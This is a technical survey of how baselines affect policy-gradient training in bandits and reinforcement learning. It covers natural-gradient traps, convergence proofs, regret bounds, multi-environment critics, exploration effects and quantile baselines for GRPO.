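The bound in the worked example is 0.38, while the true value is about 0.48. The bound is lower because it uses a fall of α|b| per draw and leaves out the increase from dividing by 1 − p. With θ₀ = −1 and b = −1, the bound rises from 0.01 at a step size of 0.1 to 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 1. In the simulation described earlier, more runs likewise ended on the bad arm as the step size rose. A smaller fixed step makes the trap rarer but does not eliminate it.

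A corollary is that *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm, grows in proportion to the number of draws, because a fixed share of runs loses 1 on every draw. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows more and more slowly.

### Equal variance, opposite results

A defender of the textbook view could reply that the trap in the example may be just an effect of very high variance. At the starting policy, the natural gradient's variance is about 15 with the baseline of −1 and about 0.27 with the baseline of 0.5.

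Chung and colleagues answer this with the equal-variance control in Proposition 2. In the two-arm bandit, b* = 1 − p, and they analyse the baseline b* + ε for every ε except −1.

If ε is below −1, the policy has a positive probability of settling on the bad arm. If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the good arm in probability, meaning that the chance of it being far from the good arm goes to zero. If ε is 1 or more, the policy gets arbitrarily close to the good arm at some point, but the proof does not show that it stays there. Because it gets this close from any starting point, it cannot settle on the bad arm. Shifts of −1.5 and +1.5 give equal variance at every policy, but only the −1.5 shift allows the policy to settle on the bad arm.

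The change comes at ε = −1 because, near the bad arm's corner, p is close to 0, so b* is close to 1 and the baseline is close to 1 + ε. The baseline is below the bad arm's reward of 0 exactly when ε is below −1, and each draw of the bad arm then makes the next one more likely. The size of the threshold equals the gap between the two rewards, so with a smaller gap a smaller shift would be enough.

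For shifts of −1.5 and +1.5 at p = 0.01, the table gives the change in the good arm's logit as a multiple of the step size.

| Shift | Bad arm comes up (99% of draws) | Good arm comes up (1% of draws) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | +151 | +1 | 227 |
| +1.5 | +2.5 | −149 | +1 | 227 |

Reversing the shift in the baseline reflects each update about its mean. With the low baseline, most draws make the policy slightly worse and a rare draw makes it much better. With the high baseline, most draws make it slightly better and a rare draw makes it much worse. The updates have the same mean and variance in both cases but opposite skew.

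The skew matters because the policy determines which samples it learns from. With the low baseline, the usual draw makes the rare corrective draw even less likely, so the correction may never happen. With the high baseline, the rare harmful draw does happen, but afterwards nearly every draw raises the probability of the good arm again. At a step size of 1, the fall of 149 takes about 60 draws to undo.

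For shifts between −1 and 0, the policy recovers from a fall in the same way, but the falls can be large. Suppose that ε is −0.5, the step size is 0.5, and training has brought p to 0.99. One draw of the bad arm lowers the logit from 4.6 to about −20. The policy now draws the bad arm nearly every time, and each draw raises the good arm's logit by only 0.25, so recovery takes dozens of draws. The proof relies on the policy repeating this cycle. Each time it comes near the good arm, it has some fixed chance of drawing that arm forever, so with unlimited attempts it is guaranteed to settle on the good arm eventually. But if training stopped partway through a recovery, the policy would almost always pick the bad arm.

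The case ε = −1 is open. In simulations, regret grew in proportion to the number of draws and some runs seemed to get stuck near the bad arm, but Chung and colleagues could not prove it.

### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

In the two-arm bandit, b* is the ideal baseline because it gives no variance and both possible updates equal +α. But minimising variance is not always best. By Theorem 1, there is a three-arm bandit on which the natural gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm, while a different baseline with larger variance reaches the best arm with probability 1.

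In the same bandit, with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, the policy now starts from equal probabilities, so b* is initially the plain average of the rewards, about 0.57. The middle arm's reward is above this, so drawing that arm raises its probability. As its probability rises, its weight in b* shrinks, and b* moves towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. The gap between 0.7 and the baseline therefore widens from 0.13 towards 0.2. The middle arm's logit rises by at least a fixed amount each time it is drawn, so the argument from the two-arm trap applies.

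The theorem does not give the probability of this failure. Its proof follows a single sequence, in which every draw is the middle arm. That sequence has a probability of about 1 in 25,000 with a step size of 0.5, and a negligible one with 0.025, the step size of the experiments. Other sequences also lead to the middle arm, so the true failure rate is higher, but the 40 simulated runs with b* from this start did very well. The failures in simulation come from the unfavourable start. So the theorem refutes the claim that minimum variance guarantees success, but it does not show that minimum variance is usually a poor choice.

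A baseline always succeeds if it is a fixed number between the best reward and the second-best, which Chung and colleagues call a *gap baseline*. With a gap baseline of 0.85, drawing the best arm raises its logit, since 1 − 0.85 is positive, and drawing either of the others lowers that arm's logit. Every draw therefore makes the best arm more probable, so its probability never falls below its starting value. This also limits the size of the best arm's updates, which are divided by that probability. Its logit then grows at a steady average rate with bounded noise, and the chance of lagging far behind that average shrinks exponentially as training continues. How fast it shrinks depends on the square of the best arm's initial probability, so the guarantee is much weaker when that probability is small.

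A gap baseline of 0.85 gives updates with higher variance than b* at almost every policy, but training with it always converges to the optimal policy. Chung and colleagues therefore argue that the probability of moving in a bad direction is a better measure of an update than its variance.

A gap baseline is hard to use in practice because setting it requires knowing the two highest rewards, and someone who knows them has little need to train the policy. The proof also assumes that each arm always gives the same reward. If rewards are noisy, the best arm's reward will sometimes fall below the baseline, and some updates will then go the wrong way. An earlier version of the paper concludes more loosely that good baselines give good trajectories a positive adjusted return and the others a negative one.

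### Sampling from a separate policy

The trap occurs only when the baseline rewards repetition and the policy samples its own training data. Proposition 3 shows that no baseline produces the trap if the policy does not sample its own training data.

Suppose a separate *behaviour policy* μ draws the actions, and the algorithm corrects for this by *importance sampling*, multiplying each update by π(a)/μ(a). The expected update does not change. For the natural gradient, the π(a) in this ratio cancels the π(a) in the denominator of the update, so the logit of the sampled arm changes by α(r(a) − b)/μ(a). The step size now depends on how often μ samples that arm, and no longer on how rare the arm has become under π.

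If a fair coin chooses the arm in the two-arm trap, with the baseline still at −1 and the step size at 0.5, drawing the good arm raises the logit θ by 2 and drawing the bad arm lowers it by 1. Drawing the bad arm still makes the policy more likely to choose it, but doesn't affect which arm the coin picks next. θ therefore follows a random walk that gains 0.5 per draw on average. After 100 draws the average gain is 50, with a standard deviation of 15, so in nearly every run the policy strongly favors the good arm.

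Proposition 3 covers any number of arms with bounded, possibly random rewards and a single best arm. Let ε_t now be the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any arm at step t. If t × ε_t² grows without limit, the trained policy converges in probability to the best arm for every bounded baseline. So ε_t can shrink towards zero, as long as it does so more slowly than 1/√t. A run caught in the on-policy trap does not meet this condition, because its ε_t shrinks exponentially.

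Mixing the current policy with a small, constant share of uniformly random choice satisfies the condition and gives EXP3, a classic bandit algorithm. Chung and colleagues assume that the trainer can choose the behaviour policy, whereas most work on off-policy learning takes it as given.

The remedy works by keeping updates bounded, which also bears on the variance account. Chung and colleagues compare the variance of different methods on three arms, using a behaviour policy that is half the current policy and half uniform. Importance sampling has higher variance when the current policy is close to uniform, but much lower variance near the corners of the probability simplex. They conclude that variance in the worst regions matters more than variance in general. This partly supports the textbook view, because the classical convergence argument holds if the variance is bounded everywhere.

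But convergence does not require bounded variance. With a constant baseline of 0.5 on two arms, the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as p approaches 1, and every run still reaches the good arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* finds that the value baseline also leaves the variance unbounded and still allows convergence with probability 1. In both cases, the large updates either help or come too rarely to prevent convergence.

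### How far the bandit results reach

The proven failures above all concern the natural policy gradient. The ordinary gradient's updates shrink near a deterministic policy, so it does not lock a run into one policy exponentially fast. Chung and colleagues prove that, with two arms, it reaches the good arm under any bounded baseline if the step sizes decrease suitably. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient bandits converge globally at any learning rate.

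The results also assume a single sample per update. Suppose each update in the two-arm trap averages ten draws instead. A run that never draws the good arm goes through the same sequence of logits as before, but it now needs ten bad draws at each step. Its probability falls from 0.48 to 0.48 to the tenth power, or about 0.0007, which is negligible for most practical purposes. But if the good arm starts with a 1% chance of being drawn, the probability of never drawing it is 97% with single draws and still 78% with batches of ten.

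The proofs also assume a bandit with one adjustable logit per arm. Chung and colleagues saw related effects in a small four-room maze, where actions have later consequences, but they have no theorem for that setting. None of these arguments covers neural networks, which share parameters across many situations, so that an update for one situation can change behaviour in another.

The preprint by Chung and colleagues says that, contrary to optimisation theory, curvature and noise do not govern learning in bandits and reinforcement learning. The conference version says instead that the standard view is "too limited". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since small steps, large batches and bounded variance all reduce or remove the risk of converging to the wrong arm, much as the standard view would predict. But for the natural gradient with single samples and a fixed step size, the theorems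 prove that two baselines with the same variance can differ in whether the policy can converge to the wrong arm.

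## The view that the path changes but the final policy does not

The ordinary gradient's steps shrink near a deterministic policy, in proportion to the probability of choosing any other action, while the natural gradient's steps do not. Proofs published since 2023 show that this is enough for ordinary softmax policy gradient to converge to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size, and the latest proofs allow nearly any baseline. On this view, the baseline affects how long a run spends on the wrong arm before converging, which can be longer than any realistic training run.

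### Why ordinary steps leave a way out

Return to the two-arm bandit with a single logit θ, where p is the good arm's probability, and suppose the policy draws the bad arm every time. Each draw lowers θ by cp, where

c = α(r_bad − b)

is the step size times the amount by which the bad arm's reward exceeds the baseline. When c is positive, each draw of the bad arm makes the next one more likely. When p is small, 1/p is approximately e^(−θ). Lowering θ by cp multiplies 1/p by e^(cp), which is about 1 + cp, so every draw adds about c to 1/p. After t draws, the good arm's probability is therefore about 1/(ct).

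The chance that the next draw is also bad is about 1 − 1/(ct). Multiplying these chances over T draws gives

exp(−(1/c)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T)) ≈ T^(−1/c)

up to a constant that depends on the starting point. This falls to zero for every positive c, so with probability 1 the run eventually draws the good arm. Under the natural gradient, each bad draw multiplies 1/p by a fixed factor instead of adding to it, and the chance of never drawing the good arm stays above zero.

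The table gives the chance that a run starting from p = 0.5 has never drawn the good arm. The middle columns come from the exact updates, and the last column comes from the formula.

| c | After 100 draws | After 10,000 draws | T^(−1/c) at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.000002% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% | 10% |

Changing the baseline alone can move a run from one row to another. Suppose the arms pay 5 and 4 and the step size is 1. With no baseline, c is 4, and about one run in 17 never draws the good arm in 10,000 draws. With a baseline of 3.5, c is 0.5, and this happens in practically no runs. With a baseline of 4 or more, drawing the bad arm no longer makes it more likely, so the chance that a run has drawn only the bad arm at least halves with every draw.

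These figures understate the delay, because one good draw is not enough to free a run that has been stuck for a long time. With c = 4, the good arm's probability after 10,000 bad draws is about 0.000025. The first good draw raises the logit by 5, but this only brings the probability to about 0.004, so the run still draws the bad arm most of the time.

Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same dependence on c. The bandit has four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a little noise, and the algorithm uses no baseline. All ten runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still stuck at a learning rate of 100, and three in ten at 1,000. For a run that has settled on the second arm, c is roughly the learning rate times 0.05, which is 0.5, 5 and 50 at the three higher learning rates. The formula then puts the chance of a million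 draws without escape at about one in a trillion, 6% and 76%. This estimate ignores the noise in the rewards, and c is somewhat larger because each arm has its own logit, but it explains why runs start getting stuck at learning rates between 10 and 100. One of the runs at 100 spent a long time on a plateau and then recovered, as the theory predicts.

### What the convergence proofs assume

A run must eventually draw the good arm to converge, but it could still go back and forth forever. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, gave the first proof that ordinary softmax policy gradient settles on the best arm at a constant step size. They assume a bandit with bounded rewards, which may be random, and no two arms with the same mean reward. They use a tiny step size of Δ²/(40 K^(3/2) R³), where Δ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards,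 K is the number of arms and R bounds the size of the rewards. The expected shortfall from the best reward then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

The noise in the sampled gradient fades as the policy nears a deterministic one. Standard optimisation theory suggests that a constant step size should fail here, but that reasoning relies on the noise staying the same while progress slows. In the two-arm bandit with a baseline of −1, the variance of the sampled gradient stays about four times its mean however close the policy gets to the bad arm's corner.

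The curvature of the reward also shrinks, because it is never larger than the true gradient G = p(1 − p). The average squared length of the sampled gradient is at most 4G. One update then gains about αG² from the slope and loses at most about 2α²G² to curvature, so both terms shrink at the same rate. Any step size α below about one half should therefore improve the expected reward at every policy. This calculation is rough because the curvature changes during a step, but the full proof has the same structure.

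The baseline affects only the factor of 4 in this calculation, which is the larger of (1 − b)² and b². With a baseline of 0.5, the factor is 0.25, and the limit on the step size rises from about one half to about eight. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that a baseline replaces the range of the rewards in their bound with the range of reward minus baseline. They conclude that a baseline improves the constants for ordinary policy gradient but can determine whether natural policy gradient converges at all.

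A baseline does not always help, though. In simulations with ten arms and a starting probability of 0.02 or 0.03 for the best one, using the average of past rewards as the baseline made learning slower than using none. Their explanation is that the policy was mostly drawing an inferior arm, so the average sat close to that arm's reward, and a rare draw of the best arm then earned only a small increase. This explanation is incomplete, because without a baseline the frequent inferior draws also push the best arm down, which offsets the difference on average at any given policy. They also prove that on some bandits, the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability.

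*Small steps no more* removes the limit on the step size. At a learning rate of 1,000, no argument about steady improvement can work, so the proof relies on counting draws. Suppose that after some point a run draws only arm i. Every other arm is then drawn finitely often, which implies that the other arms' probabilities, summed over the whole run, have a finite total. But each draw of arm i moves its logit by at most a constant times the combined probability of the other arms, so that logit moves only a finite distance in total. The same is true of the other logits, so no arm's probability can approach zero. The other arms' probabilities would then sum to infinity, which contradicts the finite total.

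So every run draws at least two arms infinitely often. The rest of the proof shows by contradiction that the best arm is one of them. If the best arm were drawn only finitely often, its logit would stay finite while the logit of the worst arm drawn infinitely often drifted downwards. That worst arm could then not be drawn infinitely more often than the best arm, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem covers bandits without ties, and its algorithm has no baseline.

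The theorem is stated without a baseline, but it covers every constant baseline. A constant baseline shifts every reward by the same amount, and the theorem allows any bounded rewards, positive or negative. It does not cover a baseline that changes during training, as the value baseline does.

Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, extended the result from bandits to problems with many states and a fixed number of steps. They proved that the algorithm draws every action infinitely often, not just two of them, and they no longer required every action to have a different value.

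Liu and colleagues adapted that proof to changing baselines. Their result holds at any constant step size if one arm is strictly best and the baseline stays within fixed bounds and depends only on what happened before the current draw. A baseline subtracts the same amount from every arm's reward, so it doesn't change the gaps between arms. The best arm's logit therefore drifts upwards by at least αΔp(1 − p) per update, where Δ is now the gap to the second-best arm. The variance of the logit's change is at most α²C²p(1 − p), where C bounds the size of reward minus baseline. The ratio of this variance to the drift is at most αC²/Δ at every policy, and over an infinite run the accumulated drift outgrows the accumulated noise.

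The minimum-variance baseline meets these conditions. As the last section described, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline can converge to a suboptimal arm in a three-armed bandit. With the same choice of baseline, the ordinary gradient always converges to the best arm.

### Three baselines with one destination

Liu and colleagues use this theorem to isolate what baselines do during training. They study parallel training, where one policy learns in several environments at once, such as the levels of a game. The example from the background section has two environments with three arms each. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. Each update draws one of the environments at random, and the policy has no information about which one it is. The first arm is best in both, so the same policy is optimal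 in both.

They compare no baseline, a *shared* value baseline (the policy's average reward across both environments) and a *conditional* value baseline (its average reward in the environment that came up). When the three arms are equally likely, the shared baseline is 0.55, and the conditional baseline is 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one. The table shows reward minus baseline for each possible draw. A positive number means the draw makes its arm more probable.

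| Environment and arm | No baseline | Shared | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, best arm | +1.00 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| Easy, middle arm | +0.90 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Easy, worst arm | +0.80 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Hard, best arm | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Hard, middle arm | +0.20 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Hard, worst arm | 0 | −0.55 | −0.20 |

In each column, the best arm averages 0.15 more than the middle arm over the two environments, and the middle arm averages 0.15 more than the worst, so the expected update is the same in all three cases. But with the shared baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever arm is drawn in the easy environment and lowers it in the hard one, even for the best arm. The conditional baseline is the only one that gives every draw's update a sensible sign.

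The difference persists however long training continues. In a single environment, once the best arm is probable enough, the value baseline exceeds every reward except the best arm's. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, this happens once the best arm's probability passes 0.7. From then on, every possible draw raises that probability, so it never falls back below 0.7. Every run reaches this stage because every run converges. Without a baseline, drawing an inferior arm with a positive reward lowers the best arm's probability. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens infinitely often, although ever more rarely.

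With several environments, the conditional baseline produces the same steady progress, but the shared baseline does so only if the best arm gives the same reward in every environment. In the example, the shared baseline approaches 0.7 as the policy converges, which is halfway between the best arm's rewards of 1 and 0.4. Each draw of the best arm in the hard environment then gives a reward 0.3 below the baseline and lowers that arm's probability. In the long run, half of all updates have this effect. The policy still converges because these decreases shrink as it gets closer and the draws in the easy environment offset them.

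A shared baseline can also slow learning without reversing any update. Liu and colleagues construct a case where the hard environment is drawn one time in twenty. In that environment, the best arm's reward exceeds the conditional baseline by 0.5 but the shared baseline by only 0.05. Inferior arms fall further below the shared baseline, which offsets this on average, but the policy still improved more slowly in 400,000 paired runs.

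They also compare the minimum-variance baseline with the conditional value baseline. The policy starts at probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the step size is 10. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 in the easy environment and half those rewards in the hard one. In the easy environment, the minimum-variance baseline is initially 0.704 and the value baseline is 0.820. The second arm's reward of 0.8 lies between them, so drawing that arm lowers the best arm's probability from 0.5 to 0.28 under the minimum-variance baseline but raises it to 0.55 under the value baseline.

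After 1,000 updates, the best arm's probability averaged 0.978 with the minimum-variance baseline and 0.9998 with the value baseline, over 20,000 runs each. The second arm was still the most probable in 2.2% of the runs with the minimum-variance baseline and in none with the value baseline. All of those runs would eventually reach the best arm. This is good evidence that variance alone does not predict the path of ordinary policy gradient, although a step size of 10 makes the effect large.

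### Critics that cannot tell environments apart

The same problem could arise in deep reinforcement learning, where one critic often serves many environments. A critic that cannot identify the environment learns the average value across them, which is the shared baseline. Liu and colleagues gave the critic, but not the policy, an arbitrary label for the environment. They tested a *FiLM* critic, which rescales its internal features for each environment, and a *multihead* critic, which has a separate output layer for each. All the runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each round of updates can move the policy.

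BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross uneven ground. The researchers trained it on 100 fixed terrains, 90 of them hard, and tested it on 100 new ones. The average final return was 90.7 with the shared critic, 155.6 with FiLM and 190.4 with the multihead critic. Making the shared critic about five times larger did not help, so the gain does not come from the extra parameters.

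Procgen is a suite of 16 arcade games whose levels a program generates. The researchers trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on 600 new ones. The average score was 21.2% higher with FiLM and 40.8% higher with the multihead critic than with the shared critic, and in every game at least one of the two beat the shared critic. The multihead critic raised the score in Bossfight from 4.4 to 9.0 but did slightly worse than the shared critic in Plunder and Heist.

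A smaller experiment in CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, tests the proposed cause more directly. When two versions of the task had the same gravity, the label made no systematic difference. When one had five times the gravity of the other, the multihead critic did better, unless every sample went to the same output layer. The label therefore helps when the environments have different values and the critic can use it to separate them.

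It is less clear that these gains come from the path effect. The conditional baseline also has lower variance at a given policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound on improvement gets better in proportion to the squared difference between the environments' values. A defender of the textbook view could therefore credit the gains to ordinary variance reduction. In PPO, a different critic can also change the expected update, because the advantage estimates usually include the critic's predictions of later rewards. Every run used a baseline, so the experiments only compare a poor baseline with a better one.

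The learning curves also do not show whether the shared critic leads to a different endpoint. With the shared critic, return levelled off below 100 on BipedalWalker, and average return on Bossfight collapsed after about 15 million steps while the other methods kept improving. As with the bandit plots, it is impossible to tell from these curves whether a run is stuck or slow, and the bandit theorem does not apply to neural networks.

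### Certain convergence and large expected regret

A theorem that every run converges does not limit how much reward a training programme loses on average, because that average depends on the slowest runs. In the two-arm bandit with c = 4, the chance of still being stuck after T draws falls like T^(−1/4). Adding up these chances gives the average number of draws a run wastes before it first finds the good arm. This average is about 760 over the first 10,000 draws and about 24,000 over the first million, and it grows without limit even though every run eventually finds the good arm. The average wait is finite only if c is below 1.

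Liu and colleagues prove that each run's average loss per draw is eventually at most a constant times log(T)/T, so each run's regret grows only logarithmically. This is compatible with expected regret growing much faster than a logarithm when c is 1 or more. The constant and the time at which the bound starts to apply vary randomly between runs, and in a few runs the bound starts to apply so late that they raise the expected regret.

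Keeping the expected regret small requires limiting the learning rate. In the best-understood case, which has two arms with noisy rewards, Baudry and colleagues (2025) showed that the expected regret is reliably logarithmic only if the learning rate η is no larger than Δ, the gap between the arms. Tor Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* derives a similar rule from a continuous-time approximation in which the rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

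The threshold comes from the odds against the best arm, (1 − p)/p. The learning signal lowers these odds at a rate proportional to ηΔ. Reward noise moves the logit up and down equally, but because the odds are an exponential function of the logit, this raises their average at a rate proportional to η², with the same constant. The average odds against the best arm therefore fall only if η is below Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, Lattimore's bound on the expected regret over a million draws is about 116, compared with a regret of 100,000 for a run that stayed on the bad arm throughout.

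The requirement is much stricter with more arms. Baudry and colleagues argue that η must shrink in proportion to 1/k for k arms. They prove that when all the inferior arms are equally bad and η is about Δ/k, regret is at most of order k² log(n)/Δ over n draws. For general gaps, Lattimore proves logarithmic regret only when η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)). With a gap of 0.1 and a million draws, that limit is about 0.00004, some 2,000 times smaller than the two-arm limit. Learning at that rate is so slow that his regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss over a million draws, so the guarantee is informative only for much longer runs.

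The small learning rate is not just an artefact of the proof. On the bandit from the background section, where the policy picks one of two nearly equal top arms almost at random, Lattimore shows that expected regret is proportional to n if η is larger than a constant times Δ² (and no larger than a constant divided by k). This is consistent with convergence with probability 1, because the number of arms in the construction must grow with the logarithm of n. For any fixed number of arms, the result applies only up to some horizon, and a run that picked the wrong arm can still recover after that.

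These thresholds concern a different cause of delay from the one the baseline controls. Lattimore's approximation leaves out the randomness in which arm the policy draws and keeps only the noise in the rewards, so subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing in his equations. In a real run both causes operate. A good baseline reduces c and stops the policy from reinforcing whatever it happens to draw, but it cannot remove the noise in the rewards. Even a run with a perfect value baseline therefore needs a small learning rate to be reliable.

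### Where the three views part

The theorems behind the three views are compatible, so the disagreement is about which of their assumptions hold in practice.

A baseline can make the natural gradient converge to the wrong arm, but it cannot do this to the ordinary gradient. Practitioners mostly use neither in its pure form. If their algorithms keep taking large steps near a deterministic policy, the concern is that the baseline could change the final policy. If the steps shrink, the concern is that it could slow convergence.

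If an engineer stops after 10,000 updates, the policy that training eventually converges to is a good guide to the one she will get when c = 0.5, but a poor guide when c = 4. Large batches and small steps make real training more like the c = 0.5 case, while an initial policy that almost never takes the best action makes it more like the c = 4 case.

Every result in this section requires the baseline to cancel out of the expected update. If a practical training method breaks that cancellation, the baseline can change the expected direction of learning, and guarantees about the ordinary gradient no longer establish where training ends.

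Most of the proofs assume a single best action. If several policies are optimal, a proof that training reaches an optimal policy, such as the one by Robertson and colleagues, does not show which one it reaches. Mei and colleagues observe that even the exact gradient favours whichever of two equally good arms starts out more probable. The baseline could therefore affect which arm training ends up favouring, because it affects the noise early in training.

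The proofs assume that every action in every state has its own logit, but a neural network shares parameters across states. No theorem described so far shows whether a large network trained with different baselines ends up with the same policy.

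## High and low baselines as an exploration setting

Ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the best arm, but only because the policy keeps drawing that arm occasionally. How long a policy keeps trying different arms depends partly on the level of the baseline. An *optimistic* baseline, which lies above the policy's current expected return, makes the policy try other actions, while a *pessimistic* one, which lies below it, makes the policy commit. The level therefore works as a crude exploration setting, though not in quite the same way as the better-known ones, and the advice on where to set it reverses when the training data come from a different policy.

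### Adding four to every reward

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto train softmax policies on ten-armed bandits whose mean rewards come from a normal distribution with a mean of 4, instead of the usual 0, and a standard deviation of 1. Their baseline is the running average of past rewards. With the baseline, the higher rewards make no difference, because the average rises by 4 too. Without it, the policy picks the best arm much less often at both of the step sizes they plot (0.1 and 0.4).

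The first few draws show why. All ten arms start with a probability of 10%. With no baseline and a step size of 0.4, a reward of 4 raises the drawn arm's probability to 35%, whichever arm it is. If that arm is drawn again and the reward is again 4, its probability rises to 63%. With a baseline of 4, a first reward of 5 raises the drawn arm's probability to only 14%, and a first reward of 3 lowers it to 7%.

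Leaving out the baseline is the same as setting it to 0, which here is 4 below the typical reward. If the rewards were centred on −4, a baseline of 0 would be 4 above the typical reward. A first reward of −4 would then cut the drawn arm's probability from 10% to about 2%, and the next draw would almost certainly be a different arm.

### Entropy bonuses and optimistic initial values

The usual way to keep a policy exploring is to add an *entropy bonus* to the reward that training maximises. This is β times the policy's entropy, where β sets the strength of the bonus. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when every action is equally likely.

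In the two-arm bandit with rewards 1 and 0, the exact gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p). With the bonus it becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − βθ)

which is zero at θ = 1/β. With β = 0.5, training heads for θ = 2, where the policy still draws the bad arm 12% of the time. No baseline changes the destination of the exact gradient in this way.

The bonus also prevents the natural-gradient trap described earlier. With a baseline of −1 and a bonus of β = 0.5, the good arm's probability settles near 10% during a long run of bad draws instead of shrinking towards zero, so the policy soon draws the good arm. Chung and colleagues point out that a bonus strong enough to keep the policy away from the wrong corner also keeps it from fully reaching the right one.

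A baseline acts only through the sampled updates, so for small steps the average change in entropy is the same for every baseline. With a step size of 1, starting at p = 0.5, the baselines of −1 and 2 from the background section still give the same average entropy after one update. After two updates, the average is 0.570 with the baseline of −1 and 0.586 with the baseline of 2, out of a maximum of 0.693. This small gap comes entirely from the second draw.

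*Optimistic initial values* are a closer relative of the high baseline. They are used in value-based learning, where the agent estimates each action's value and picks the action with the highest estimate. Sutton and Barto start every estimate at 5 on bandits whose mean rewards lie around 0. Whichever action the agent tries, the reward is lower than the estimate, so the estimate drops and the agent moves on to another action. The agent therefore explores widely even though it always picks the action with the highest estimate. It does worse at first than an agent that starts from estimates of 0 and picks at random 10% of the time, but better later on.

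In value-based methods, optimism about an arm fades as the agent tries it, because the estimate approaches the arm's true value. A fixed baseline above every reward stays too high, so the best arm loses probability each time the policy draws it. A learned critic that starts out too high is closer to the value-based case, since its optimism should fade as it learns. But it has only one estimate per state, so it cannot record which actions the agent has already tried.

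### Four rooms and three goals

Chung and colleagues tested a case that does not arise in bandits, where an agent must pass a mediocre reward to reach a better one. They built a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms, with the agent starting in the upper-left room. The two adjacent rooms have goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room has a goal worth 1. A discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces these to about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.87, so the far goal is still the best.

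They trained a separate set of logits for each square with the natural gradient and computed the expected return of every move exactly, so a learned critic could not introduce errors. The baselines were again b* + ε, with the minimum-variance baseline b* now computed for each square. They ran each setting 50 times and tracked the returns and the entropy of both the agent's moves and the squares it visited.

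The entropy of the moves fell faster with low baselines, and some of those agents settled too early on poor policies. With ε = −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit, so its return was 0. No return in the grid is as high as 1, so b* − 1 is always negative, and every move has a return above it, even a step into a wall. Once the agent has stopped reaching goals, all its moves have an expected return of 0, and the baseline of −1 reinforces whichever one it makes.

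Agents with high baselines kept more entropy and tended to earn more, but their returns levelled off below the optimum. Near the optimal policy, the baseline b* + ε can exceed the return of even the best move, so each time the agent makes that move, it becomes slightly less likely to make it again.

The ordinary gradient gave less clear results in the same rooms. With fixed shifts, +ε and −ε performed similarly. Chung and colleagues suspected that the shifts were poorly scaled, because the return minus b* ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1 even within one episode. They then made each shift proportional to the gap between the best move's return and b*. The high baselines now produced more entropy than the low ones, but lower returns. They write that they do not fully understand why the two gradients differ.

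In a smaller grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, the ordinary gradient behaved more like the bandits. Over 100 runs per setting, higher constant baselines made the agent more likely to end on an optimal policy, while negative ones made it converge faster, sometimes to an inferior policy. Chung and colleagues add that a large enough baseline raises the variance and hurts performance. So the best level is somewhere in the middle, as with other exploration settings, and these experiments don't show how to find it in a new problem.

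### Why the value baseline tends to be optimistic

The value baseline equals the current expected return, so it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic by the definition above. Chung and colleagues call it optimistic relative to b*. Because b* gives likely actions less weight, it is usually lower than the value baseline once training favours high-reward actions.

In the three-arm bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, suppose training has brought the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value baseline is then 0.81, while b* is 0.62 because it gives the best arm only 29% of the weight despite that arm's 60% probability. The middle arm's reward of 0.7 lies between the two baselines, so drawing that arm makes it more likely under b* and less likely under the value baseline. The value baseline's optimism is useful here because it discourages an arm that is good but not the best.

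A policy that still favours poor arms gets no such help. If its arm probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the value baseline is 0.31 and b* is 0.57.

Experiments with the ordinary gradient fit this account. When Chung and colleagues started the policy on this bandit with equal probabilities, runs with b* learned more slowly than runs with the value baseline or b* + 1/2. With b* − 1/2, some runs had not reached the best arm when training stopped.

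### Steering entropy with a quantile

Engineers who train language models on problems with checkable answers face the same choice. In a common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores each one 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the baseline is the group's average score. The entropy can collapse, so that the model repeats a narrow set of solutions, or explode, so that the responses become too random to learn from.

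*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controls the entropy by using the K-quantile of the scores as the baseline instead of their average, with K adjustable between 0 and 1. When responses are scored 0 or 1, the baseline is 0 if the share of correct responses is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose K is 0.4 and the model writes ten responses. If six or fewer are correct, the baseline is 0, so the correct responses have positive advantages and the wrong ones have an advantage of zero. If seven or more are correct, the baseline is 1, so the wrong responses have negative advantages and the correct ones have an advantage of zero. The method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With a tuned K, about 80% of the responses have an advantage of zero.

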